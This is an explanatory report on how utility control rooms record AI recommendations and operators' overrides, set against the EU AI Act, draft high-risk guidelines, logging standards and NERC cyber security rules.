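# Audit trails and override logs for AI recommendations in utility operations

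## How AI advice reaches a control room, and what is already recorded there

An audit trail for AI recommendations is a linked, time-ordered set of records that lets a reviewer reconstruct a decision a person made with advice from an AI system. In a utility (a company that supplies electricity, water, gas or heat, or runs the network carrying it), these decisions concern physical equipment, such as which circuit breaker to open, how much a power station should produce, or when to take a pump out of service. An override log records cases where the person rejected, changed or reversed the advice, or switched the AI off. After a blackout or a burst main, regulators, investigators and courts may need both.

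Utilities have kept logs of their equipment for decades. AI advice is newer, and it often reaches the control room without passing through the systems that write those logs.

### From the substation to the control room

Utilities run their equipment through operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical devices such as breakers, pumps and valves. Engineers often describe OT with the Purdue model, which sorts systems into levels by their distance from the physical process. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the U.S. cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other agencies, uses a version with levels 0 to 5. Level 0 contains sensors and actuators. Level 1 contains local controllers, including the remote terminal units that gather measurements at a substation and pass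 commands to its equipment. Level 2 contains the supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which collects field measurements and sends operators' commands, along with the screens that display the results. Level 3 covers a whole site or region and includes the historian, a database of time-stamped measurements. Levels 4 and 5 are ordinary business networks.

A human operator in the control room decides on commands and issues them. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) reports that the United States has about 140 primary and backup control rooms for electricity transmission alone, which take in data from hundreds of thousands of substations every few seconds. The data contain gaps and contradictions. The paper gives the example of a line that appears to carry 58 MW although the breakers at its ends appear to be open, which means that either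 a measurement or the computer model of the network is wrong. The state estimator, part of a software suite called the energy management system, reconciles the measurements with the network model, typically within 60 seconds, and produces a consistent snapshot of voltages and flows. Other programs then use the snapshot to calculate what would happen if a line or generator failed. An AI tool that takes its inputs from the energy management system therefore works from an estimate, which can differ from the raw measurements in the historian.

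According to Choi and colleagues, operators work in a fairly regular order. They collect data, put it in context, compare it with expected operation, consider what happens if any abnormality persists, look for a procedure, weigh recommendations from other operators, act, and check the result. Advice has therefore long been part of the job, but until recently it came from a colleague at the next desk or on the phone.

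The pressure to add software to that list comes mainly from the volume of information operators have to monitor. An operator has eight local monitors on average, plus wall displays. Choi and colleagues estimate, based on the size of the Texas network, that operators could have faced more than 100,000 alarms a day during the 2021 Texas winter storm, compared with a usual 1,000. The tools also connect poorly with one another. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) found that staff had to read the outputs of separate systems one by one and draw their own conclusions.

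### Informing, recommending and acting

AI can inform an operator, recommend an action, or control equipment directly. These categories fit individual outputs better than whole products, since one product may do two of these things on the same screen.

AI is most often used to inform operators. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that most AI tools energy companies have piloted or deployed do forecasting. ERCOT, which manages about 90% of the electric load in Texas, is typical. Its white paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two working tools that forecast how much energy the state's batteries hold and how much power large flexible consumers will draw, from two hours to a week ahead. Neither tool recommends an action. The paper also lists a detector of abnormal market prices among the techniques "already deployed",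 but a page later it says ERCOT "is developing" the detector and uses a rule-based model in the meantime, so it is safer to treat the detector as a prototype.

A recommendation, by contrast, proposes an action and takes effect only if a person acts on it. Most publicly documented tools of this kind are for electric utilities. Accounts from water, gas and heat utilities are much harder to find, although their operational technology has a similar structure. The clearest deployed case is GridOptions, at the Dutch transmission company TenneT. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues) describes software that makes day-ahead and intraday recommendations for reconnecting the network so that power flows around a congested line. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a survey, calls it the first decision-support tool for such switching in real control rooms.

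*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions, which gives operators a set of deliberately different plans and shows the advantages and disadvantages of each, partly to discourage them from relying on it too much or too little. People carry out every action. Offering several plans complicates record-keeping, because a reviewer who sees only the chosen plan cannot tell whether the operator passed over a better one.

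The California Independent System Operator (California ISO), which runs most of that state's grid, has gone the furthest with large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Its tool, Genie, reviews requests to take lines and generators out of service. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, the ISO's own account by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, describes a prototype that would flag anomalies in the requests and recommend next steps based on operating procedures and similar past events, leaving final authority to operators. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, a 2026 article by Khuhro, a senior vice-president of the supplier OATI, says that Genie is now in production and works through more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night. That may well be right, as an ISO employee presented the work on a panel that OATI convened, but the claim comes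 from the company selling the product. Genie also mixes two uses of AI, since flagging an incomplete request informs the reviewer, while suggesting a next step is a recommendation.

Other projects are further from daily use. The U.S. National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) presented its eGridGPT as the first research effort to apply large language models to control-room decisions. The research platform pairs a language model with a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid on which the software can test a proposed remedy before an operator sees it. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), slides from the same laboratory under its new name, describe eGridGPT as giving "holistic recommendations to grid operators". Choi's *Control Room of the Future* (2026) shows an alarm dashboard built on eGridGPT that runs an AI model on local machines. A chapter on potential uses in ERCOT's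 paper states in the present tense that language models "assist operators" and can recommend cutting off customers in an emergency, so these statements may not describe current practice.

AI that acts directly exists mainly close to the equipment. CISA notes that some modern local controllers run small pre-trained models for tasks such as balancing load or maintaining a known safe state. No operator reviews the output before it takes effect, so operators can only reverse the action or switch the model off. If such a system sends its commands through SCADA, the ordinary command log will show them. Recommendations are harder to trace this way than automatic actions, because the software only displays words or figures on a screen and a person issues the command.

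GridOptions and Genie make most of their recommendations hours or more before the event, which leaves time to think and, in principle, to write down reasons. Tools that advise during a fault would leave much less time.

### Records that utilities already keep

In a hypothetical example, an advisory tool in a transmission control room recommends at 14:02 that the operator cut a generator's output by 80 MW to relieve an overloaded line. The operator cuts it by 50 MW.

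Control rooms typically keep five kinds of record that bear on such an episode. Details vary between utilities and suppliers, but the usual contents are these:

| Existing record | Usual contents | In the 14:02 example |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm and event journal | Time, equipment, type of alarm, when an operator acknowledged it | The overload alarm and its acknowledgement |
| Command log | Time, account, device, value or state sent, confirmation from the equipment | An instruction to lower the generator by 50 MW |
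| Historian | Time-stamped measurements | Generator output falling by 50 MW, and the change in flow on the line |
| Operator's written log | Free-text notes, instructions received, handover to the next shift | Perhaps "reduced unit, line overload" |
| Recorded calls | Speech on control-room telephone lines | The conversation with the power station, if the operator rang |

None of the five records contains the 80 MW figure unless the operator typed it or said it on the phone. A reviewer with all five would see an overload and a sensible-looking response, and would have no reason to suspect that an AI system had proposed anything else.

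Several explanations fit those records equally well. Staff at the power station may have told the operator that 50 MW was all it could manage quickly. The operator may have known that switching work would soon take load off the line, distrusted the tool after a bad recommendation the week before, or misread the screen. The tool may have recommended 50 MW and the operator complied, or no tool may have been running. The command log is identical in all these cases, although they imply very different things about the operator, the tool and the utility's procedures.

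Outright refusal leaves even less of a record. If the operator had read the recommendation and decided to do nothing, the command log would have no entry. The historian would show that the line stayed overloaded, but an investigator could not tell whether the operator had considered the recommendation and refused it or had missed it.

Running the tool again on the same inputs can reproduce its advice if the program is deterministic and the inputs were well preserved. A language model may respond differently to the same input because, as CISA points out, engineers usually build in randomness. The inputs may also be lost. Choi and colleagues report that real-time data update every 4 to 10 seconds, and a historian that stores raw measurements does not necessarily store the state estimator's snapshot that the tool used. The interface that Choi and colleagues propose for eGridGPT would compose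 each display from the operator's question or the current alarm, so knowing the standard screen layout would not establish what the operator saw.

Traces of the advice may survive elsewhere. Software commonly writes its own logs, and a tool like Genie answers with references to past requests and procedures. But these records begin outside the control room's own systems. As of 2025, GridOptions was a standalone tool not yet integrated with the other control-room systems, according to Leyli-abadi and colleagues. Genie runs in OATI's data centres, according to Latitude Media, so any raw log of its advice begins on a supplier's machines. CISA places most language models on business networks, at levels 4 and 5, where they may receive data exported from OT. An investigator can therefore find the advice and the command in separate systems, with separate clocks and retention periods, and no common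 identifier to connect them.

Even ordinary operational data can be hard to assemble. ERCOT archives SCADA telemetry, readings from faster grid sensors, meter data and market data, yet its white paper describes much of the data its applications generate as incomplete, inconsistent, scattered and hard to access. Khuhro lists auditability among the defining traits of OATI's approach and mentions citations and operator override, but his article does not explain what Genie stores when a reviewer disagrees with its output.

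Operators could close part of the gap by noting each piece of AI advice in the written log. This is feasible on a quiet afternoon, but during a storm with tens of thousands of alarms, the notes would probably be thinnest for the decisions an investigator most wants to understand.

### Recommendation, override, lapse and audit trail

Filling the gap requires a recommendation record and a response record. The recommendation record stores one recommendation, including its inputs, the model version and what the screen displayed. The response record covers what the operator did with that recommendation, when they did it, and the reason they gave. An audit trail links the two records to each other and to the command, alarm and measurement records the utility already keeps.

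The operator's choice of 50 MW instead of the recommended 80 MW is an override, which is any human decision to reject, change or reverse an AI recommendation, or to switch the AI off. Control-room staff also use the word for a different act, typing in a value by hand to replace a faulty measurement. Calling a decision an override doesn't imply that it was right or wrong, and 50 MW may have been the better choice here.

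Suppose instead that the operator had been on the phone, the flow on the line had dropped on its own, and the tool had withdrawn its proposal at 14:10. That would be a lapse, a recommendation that expired without a recorded human response. The operator may have agreed with it, disagreed with it or never seen it. Counting lapses as refusals would overstate how often operators resist the tool, while counting them as consent would record approvals that nobody gave.

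Utilities also keep security logs, which record logins, failed passwords, changes to permissions and settings, and connections between machines, to help detect and trace intrusion or misuse. For the 14:02 case, the security log might show that the operator's account was active at a particular workstation and had permission to dispatch the generator, but even a complete log could leave the 80 MW unknown. The advice and the reason for departing from it are in the decision record, meaning the recommendation record and the response record together. The decision record still depends on the security log, because a stated reason is worth little if anyone on the shift could have entered it under the operator's name.

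## What European law requires to be recorded

In the European Union, the main legal duty to keep logs of an AI system comes from the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The duty covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk, and for utilities it starts in December 2027. It falls on both the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. For an advisory tool in a control room, the provider is usually the software supplier and the deployer is the utility.

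A utility can become a provider without developing anything. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) lists the ways this happens under Article 25, including substantially modifying a high-risk system, putting one's own brand on it, and using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose. A utility that sets up an off-the-shelf chatbot to advise on emergency switching could take on the provider's duties, including building the logging. The original supplier must then help with documentation and technical access unless, under the text as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system.

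### Logs, oversight and incident reports

*Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The provider has to build this capability. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, helping the provider monitor its product after sale, and helping the deployer monitor the system in operation.

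For utilities, Article 12 specifies only those purposes. It doesn't list fields or mention the output, the model version or what the screen displayed. The provider therefore decides whether the 80 MW figure from the 14:02 example is relevant enough to log. A log without outputs would probably fail the test, because it would be hard to argue that anyone can monitor an advisory tool without its advice. Article 13 adds that the instructions for use must describe, where relevant, how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs.

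Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. In the 14:02 case, the operator must be free to send 50 MW instead of 80. A tool can meet this requirement without a reject button, because an operator can disregard advice on a screen by doing something else.

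Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, to keep the automatically generated logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Both duties cover only logs under the party's own control. If a European utility used a tool that ran on its supplier's machines, as Genie does in California, the supplier might hold the only logs, and the utility would have none to keep. Six months is also short for investigating a blackout. If an investigator first asked for the logs seven months afterward, both companies could have lawfully deleted them, unless the system's purpose called for a longer period.

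Under Article 26(5), the utility must monitor the system in line with the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the Act) and suspend use. If the utility identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

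Article 73 requires the provider to formally report serious incidents. As adopted in 2024, the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of several harms, including death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, and a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. The provider generally must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, but within 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. Before informing the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

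Two features of Article 73 limit its use for reconstructing decisions. The word "irreversible" fits a destroyed transformer more easily than a six-hour blackout after which all power is restored. The trigger for reporting is also an incident or malfunction of the AI system, so if an operator rejected the tool's sound advice and a line failed, the provider could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report. In addition, providers already subject to equivalent reporting duties under other EU law need to report only infringements of fundamental rights under Article 73, which could matter to a utility that builds its own tool.

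### Whether anyone must log an override

None of these articles expressly requires anyone to log an override, although Article 14 requires that people be able to override the system and Article 12 requires logs of relevant events.

The Act specifically requires records of human review only for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd against a database. Article 14(5) generally forbids anyone to act on a match until at least two people have separately verified it, and Article 12(3)(d) requires the system's logging capability to identify those people. Article 12(3) also requires it to record the start and end time of each use, the reference database and the input data that led to a match. Since lawmakers evidently thought about recording human review, a supplier of grid software could fairly argue that they would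 have named other systems if they had meant to include them.

The opposite argument relies on the purposes in Article 12(2). If operators reject a tool's advice on one substation nine times out of ten, that is strong evidence that something is wrong with the tool, and both the provider and the utility would need that evidence for monitoring. On this reading, an override is a relevant event even though no article names it. The special rule for biometrics sets a minimum for those systems and doesn't restrict what the general rule can cover.

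The second argument seems stronger where the operator responds inside the tool. Clicking "reject" changes the state of the software, and a provider that recorded everything except that click would struggle to justify the omission. The argument is much weaker where the operator reads the advice and then sends a different command through SCADA, because the tool may have no connection to the command system and the Act does not expressly require anyone to build one. Neither argument extends to recording the operator's reason. A tool could log its 80 MW recommendation at 14:02 in full compliance with Article 12 without recording why the operator chose 50 MW.

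### Which utility systems are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make an AI system high-risk. Point 2 covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, set out how the Commission interprets these categories.

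According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the draft treats a system as high-risk only if it is intended as a safety component, its use concerns one of the listed kinds of infrastructure, and the organisation using it is a designated critical entity. Under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, each EU country designates the organisations whose failure would seriously disrupt essential services. The same software can therefore be high-risk at a national transmission company but not at a small local network. A utility doesn't have to tell its supplier that it has been designated. It may instead require high-risk compliance in its procurement documents, so a supplier may learn from a tender that it has to build the logs.

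The draft defines a safety component narrowly, as a system that directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity by reducing, preventing, controlling or mitigating risks of physical harm or property damage. McCann FitzGerald counts six qualifying functions, including detecting situations that may directly lead to physical harm, detecting maintenance needs that may directly compromise physical integrity, and supervising another system that performs a safety function. Systems that only support, inform or optimise do not qualify, and neither do those used only for cybersecurity.

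The European Commission has published examples for each kind of utility:

| Utility | Example | High-risk under the draft? | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Pressure sensor in a monitoring system | Yes | Meets the definition of a safety component |
| Water | Prediction of sewage overflow that affects drinking water | Yes | Meets the definition of a safety component |
| Gas | Predictive maintenance for pipelines | No | Existing safety systems work independently |
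| Heat | Patrol robots in heating plants | No | They detect problems but cannot intervene |
| Electricity | Anomaly detection that supports decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Yes | None given |
| Electricity | Demand forecasting to optimise the grid | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Electricity | Warnings of impending outages, sent to the control centre | No | One precaution among several, not essential to safe operation |
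| Electricity | Forecasts of grid imbalances | No | No direct link between the system and the harm |

An anomaly detector that informs a decision to shut equipment down seems to affect safety more directly than a demand forecast does. The forecast helps a utility plan for tomorrow's consumption, and if it is wrong, other systems still keep the grid within its limits.

Another example on the same list makes the scope unclear. The Commission excludes a system that detects anomalies in grid data "so that they are checked by the human operator", reasoning that it only enriches the decision-making process, but includes the detector that supports decisions about critical functions. Both systems find anomalies in the data of a running grid and pass them to a person. The Commission mentions later improvements to grid operation as one possible use of the excluded system's output, which may be the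 intended difference. But the description also covers checks by an operator on shift, so a supplier could describe the same product either way.

The outage example raises a similar problem. The AI warns the control centre, and the operator can then switch loads to prevent the outage. The Commission excludes the system from the high-risk category partly because it does not act by itself. Yet Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that, under the general part of the same draft, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk. The two positions are consistent if the deciding factor is the other safeguards, not the operator's presence. The final guidelines would be more useful if they made that explicit.

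As far as has been reported, these guidelines are still drafts. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, an article by a compliance software vendor, reports that the Commission extended its consultation from 23 June to 23 July and plans to adopt the final version at the end of 2026. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* gives the same schedule. The final version will be an interpretation and not law, although market surveillance authorities will probably start from it.

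### How much advice escapes the duty

If the Commission adopted its draft unchanged, the logging duty would not cover most of the advice that control rooms get from AI today. The draft excludes forecasting, the most common use, and assistants that base recommendations on predicted energy consumption at transmission, regional or local level. It also excludes outage warnings, the example closest to live operator advice. Among the electricity examples, the only advisory function still covered is anomaly detection for critical functions.

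GridOptions, TenneT's congestion tool, would probably fall outside the scope of this test, although one could describe it as protecting the grid's physical integrity because congestion can overload equipment. The tool only gives advice, hours or a day ahead, and automatic protection would still disconnect an overloaded line. In the gas pipeline example, independent safety systems likewise took the tool out of scope. The Commission doesn't discuss GridOptions, so this conclusion is an inference from its examples.

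The July 2026 amendment makes it less certain which systems count as safety components. Under its new definition, a component has a safety function if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to property or to people's health and safety. A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. These provisions match the narrow approach in the draft guidelines, but Article 6(1b) counts a system as a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety, even if Article 6(1a) would otherwise exclude it.

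A tool that recommends which switches to open before a crew repairs a line may well be a safety component under the wording of Article 6(1b), even if its supplier sells it as a time-saver. If it names the wrong switch and the operator follows the recommendation, the crew could be working on a live line. A supplier would reply that the failure alone endangers nobody, because the operator's check and the crew's own voltage test are there to catch the error before anyone is hurt. The answer depends largely on whether regulators assess the failure with or without those safeguards. The Commission published its draft two months before the amendment appeared in the Official Journal.

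Article 6(3) provides another exemption, for systems that fall within Annex III but pose no significant risk, such as those that only perform a preparatory task. McCann FitzGerald expects it to matter little for critical infrastructure, because a system that directly protects physical integrity does more than a preparatory task. A provider that uses this exemption must document its assessment before putting the system on the market and register the system in an EU database. A provider that decides its tool is not a safety component does not have to register it under this provision, so outsiders may be unable to see how it reached that decision.

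### Dates, and systems already in use

The logging, oversight and retention duties were originally due to apply to utilities from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include critical infrastructure. For AI built into products that EU product-safety law already regulates, the date is 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said they postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. The substance of Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 did not change.

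Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act, and the postponement does not name it. However, the article applies to high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk do not start until December 2027. A supplier of control-room software therefore seems to have nothing to report under Article 73 before then.

Under the amended Article 111(2), a high-risk system placed on the market or put into service before the starting date is exempt from the Act unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers all units of the same type and model, even if only one was placed on the market or put into service before that date. If a supplier sells the first copy of its tool in November 2027, a utility that buys the same model in 2029 has no right under the Act to Article 12 logging, as long as the design is unchanged.

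It is hard to say when the design of this kind of software counts as unchanged. Suppliers retrain forecasting models on new data and replace the language model behind an assistant when a better one comes out. Neither the article nor its explanatory recital specifies whether either step is a significant change. Replacing the underlying model seems to be one, but routine retraining on another year of data seems much less so, although it can change what the tool recommends.

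A separate deadline of 2 August 2030 applies to high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities, even if their design does not change. This may cover a waterworks run as a department of a city council. It is less clear whether it also covers a state-owned company that operates commercially, as many European utilities do.

### The two logging standards

Because Article 12 is brief, most of the detail will come from technical standards. These are voluntary, but a provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has cited in its Official Journal, is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers.

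Two standards deal with logging, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European draft prEN 18229-1. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the international standard supplies the technical foundation and the European one ties it to the AI Act. The European draft accordingly lists ISO/IEC 24970 among the documents needed to apply it.

The draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), defines traceability in general as the ability to trace an AI system and its history. For Article 12, a note says that the logs must allow someone to reconstruct how the system was functioning, in enough detail for an authority or the provider to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

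The recording that European law requires is narrower than what an investigator of the 14:02 case needs. A log could prove that the tool was running the approved version on a task it was designed for, yet omit the operator's response.

The draft's concept of an event is more promising. It defines an event as a change of state or of a set of circumstances, and a note extends this to an expected change that does not occur. A lapse could therefore count as an event, because the expected response never came. The examples in the draft's introduction are all technical, though. They include changes in sensor readings, alarm states, prediction accuracy, computing resources, security status and data quality, and none is a person's response to advice. The contents list includes a clause on events that help the deployer monitor operation, where responses would fit, but only the clause on remote biometric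 identification mentions the people who review an output in its heading.

The CEN draft also ties the amount of logging to the danger. The provider must decide what level of traceability suits the system's purpose, then answer questions about the hazardous situations it has identified, and some answers trigger extra requirements. The first question is whether any associated harm is irreversible. If it is, the provider must keep logs until the harm can be identified and attributed, which could be far longer than the six months in the Act. For example, if contaminated drinking water could cause an illness that doctors diagnose only years later, the provider would have to keep the logs of an AI system involved in that hazard for that long.

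This longer period applies only to hazards that the provider has identified in its own risk analysis. It also depends on CEN's definition of harm, which covers injury, damage to health and interference with fundamental rights. Damage to property and disruption of critical infrastructure count only when they can lead to one of those. An overload that ruins a transformer without endangering anyone would not extend the retention period.

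Neither standard gives a provider legal protection yet. ISO/IEC's draft *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025) was put to a vote from November 2025 to February 2026, and by June 2026, according to Smith, it had reached the final-draft stage, the last before publication. The European draft has been open for comment by national standards bodies since 28 May 2026, and its catalogue entry gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date. If that date holds, providers would have about six months before the duties begin. But the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The timeline lists one harmonised standard for high-risk AI as published, on quality management, and the rest as still in development.

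### The 80 MW recommendation under these rules

Suppose the 14:02 tool runs at a European transmission company that its government has designated as a critical entity. Electricity supply is on the list, so the tool meets the infrastructure and entity conditions, and its classification depends on whether it is a safety component.

The tool could count as high-risk because it supports decisions about load distribution and grid stability, which the Commission names as critical functions in its anomaly detection example. Relieving an overloaded line also protects the line. But the tool closely resembles the excluded outage warning. It alerts the control centre to a problem, an operator decides what to do, and automatic protection would disconnect the line if no one acted on the alert. The second comparison is closer, since in the outage example, too, an operator takes precautionary action after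 a warning. The 80 MW tool is therefore probably not high-risk under the current draft. If so, none of the duties above would apply, and any record of the 80 MW would depend on other rules, the utility's contract with its supplier, or the utility's own choice.

Fairly small changes in the facts could reverse that answer. The provider's description of the product matters most, because the provider determines the intended purpose. A tool sold to reduce the cost of redispatch (changing generators' output to relieve congestion) is an optimiser, but the same program has a safety function if the provider markets it as a way to prevent equipment damage and cascading failures.

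Article 6(1b) would also be harder to avoid if the utility removed an independent overload alarm because the tool had proved reliable, since this would greatly weaken the argument that the tool is only one safeguard among several. The same would be true if the utility let the tool adjust the settings of the protection equipment, because supervising a safety system is itself one of the six safety functions. If the tool could send the 80 MW command directly, the utility could also no longer argue that the tool does not act by itself.

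Combining the tool with other software could also put it in the high-risk class. Mondaq reports that the draft treats several AI systems as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision, and that this extends to agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. A supplier could not avoid the high-risk class by selling the overload detector and the recommendation engine as separate products if they work together to protect the line.

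## What North American and other rules and guidance require

The mandatory reliability rules for the North American power grid have no logging requirement specific to AI. They do regulate control-room computers, staff and analysis in detail, and an AI tool can fall under them like any other software. Because the rules mainly address cyberattacks, misheard instructions and bad data, the records they require cover only some parts of a decision made with AI advice.

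The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) develops these rules, called reliability standards. In the United States, they become binding once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) explains that NERC, under FERC's oversight, or FERC itself can then enforce them. Canadian provinces bring the standards into force separately. British Columbia, for example, made *COM-002-4*, a standard on control-room communication, mandatory from 1 April 2017.

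NERC's standards protect the Bulk Electric System, which is broadly the high-voltage network and the larger power stations connected to it. Most local distribution equipment is outside their scope, as are water, gas and heat. If the 14:02 tool from the earlier example ran in an American transmission control room, it would be about as clearly within that scope as an advisory tool can be.

### Security event logs

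CIP-007, one of NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection standards on cyber security, comes closest to a general logging duty. *CIP-007-6*, the version now in force, requires utilities to log at least three types of event: successful logins, failed logins and other failed access attempts, and malicious code. Utilities use the logs to identify cyber security incidents and investigate them afterwards. For the most important systems, staff must also review a summary or sample of the logs at least every 15 days, in case an intrusion has gone unnoticed.

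That list includes neither AI outputs nor operator decisions, so a utility could comply fully without storing the 80 MW recommendation or the operator's reason for choosing 50 MW.

The standard requires control centres to keep event logs for at least the last 90 days, where technically feasible, and evidence of compliance for three calendar years. But NERC accepts, as evidence of log retention, a report showing that the system was set to keep logs for 90 days or more. A year after an incident, an auditor could therefore confirm that the utility had logged every login that day, even though the log no longer existed. The enforcement body can order a utility to keep specific evidence longer as part of an investigation, but this preserves the log only if the order arrives before the utility deletes it. The EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months, about twice as long as the standard's 90 days.

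Whether CIP-007 applies to an AI tool depends mostly on where the tool runs. The standard covers systems that utilities have rated high or medium impact, based on how much their failure could harm the grid. Under NERC's glossary, a device is part of such a system if its loss or misuse would harm the grid within 15 minutes. An advisory tool might not meet that test, since operators can work without it. But the standard also covers any other device connected inside the same electronic security perimeter (the protected boundary around a control network). A utility that installs the 14:02 tool inside that boundary must log who signs in to it. If the same tool runs in a supplier's data centre, as the California ISO's Genie does, the rule probably doesn't apply.

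CIP-007 also doesn't ensure that a reviewer can tell who made a decision. Utilities must have a way to authenticate people who log in, but they may still use shared accounts, as long as they identify everyone authorised to use each one. If three operators share an account at the dispatch desk, the required list narrows the 50 MW decision to those three people but doesn't show which of them made it.

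### The 2026 revision of the standards

On 19 March 2026, FERC approved new versions of 11 of the cyber security standards, including CIP-007 and the standard on software baselines. The revision concerns virtualization, in which one physical computer runs several software-based machines. This is relevant to AI tools because they often run on shared servers.

NERC's *CIP-007-7*, which FERC approved with minor corrections as version 7.1, keeps the same three types of logged event and the same 90-day period. The new version also covers shared hardware that supports a covered system, and it forbids virtual machines that are part of a high- or medium-impact system from sharing a processor or memory with virtual machines that are not. A utility that wanted to run an AI tool on the same server as its SCADA software would have to keep the two from sharing a processor or memory, or bring the tool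 under the rules, which would include logging its logins.

When a requirement is technically infeasible, a utility must at present apply for an exception in many cases. Under the revision's new wording, "per system capability", the utility can decide for itself that a system cannot meet the requirement, document the limit and choose an equally effective alternative. FERC gives the example of a "black box" device with few settings. A sealed AI appliance that could not log its own events would seem to fit that description.

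FERC worried that nobody outside the utility would know about these exceptions. It ordered NERC to develop clear criteria, require utilities to report when they use the exception, and send FERC an annual summary with anonymized data, but it did not require prior approval. A future investigator might therefore find a document explaining why an AI appliance had lawfully kept no security log.

Sources differ on when the new versions start. The new versions become binding on the first day of the first calendar quarter that is 24 months after the order took effect. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) says the order took effect on 26 May 2026 and the new versions start on 1 April 2028. But 24 months from 26 May 2026 is 26 May 2028, and the next quarter begins on 1 July, so 1 July 2028 looks more likely. Utilities may adopt the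 new versions early, at 6, 12 or 18 months after the order took effect, if they notify the regional body that oversees them.

### Software baselines

A reviewer of the 14:02 case would need to know which version of the tool produced the 80 MW figure. CIP-010, NERC's standard on configuration changes, comes closest to requiring a record of this. The version in force requires utilities to record a baseline for each high- or medium-impact system, listing the operating system or firmware, the installed software with its versions, custom software, open network ports and security patches. Utilities must authorise and document changes to the baseline and update it within 30 days of a change. They must keep evidence for three calendar years, as under CIP-007.

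For conventional software, the baseline history could settle the question. It is less reliable for AI because the model can change while the program's version number stays the same. If the supplier retrained the 14:02 tool on Sunday and loaded a new file of model parameters, a utility might reasonably have treated the file as data and left the baseline unchanged. Two utilities with the same product could therefore hold different but defensible records. The baseline also omits the settings that shape a language model's answer, such as the instructions it receives before the operator's question.

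The 2026 revision makes the baseline less central. FERC describes the change as broadening change management beyond "a baseline-only configuration", because virtual systems are no longer tied to particular servers. *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026), a note from the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that utilities may create, move, clone, rebuild or remove virtual machines as they go, and warns that this can complicate forensic investigations. The machine that recommended 80 MW at 14:02 might no longer exist by the evening. An investigator would then depend on the utility's records of how it built the machine and on any logs it had copied elsewhere.

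Utilities also depend on their suppliers for some of this evidence. Morgan Lewis notes that a utility remains responsible for demonstrating compliance even when another company performs the work, and that auditors on site may need a supplier's documents overnight. The firm recommends that service contracts require suppliers to cooperate with such requests. A contract that requires the supplier to provide configuration records quickly could also cover the tool's past recommendations, although the standards don't require the utility to ask for them.

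### Instructions between people

NERC regulates spoken and written commands closely because a misheard switching order can cause a blackout or kill someone. Its standard *COM-002-4* requires the companies that run the grid to have protocols for staff who issue and receive an "Operating Instruction". When one person gives another a spoken instruction, the issuer must listen to the receiver repeat it, then confirm the repetition if it is correct or reissue the instruction if it is wrong. FERC approved this version of the standard in *Communications Reliability Standards* (2015).

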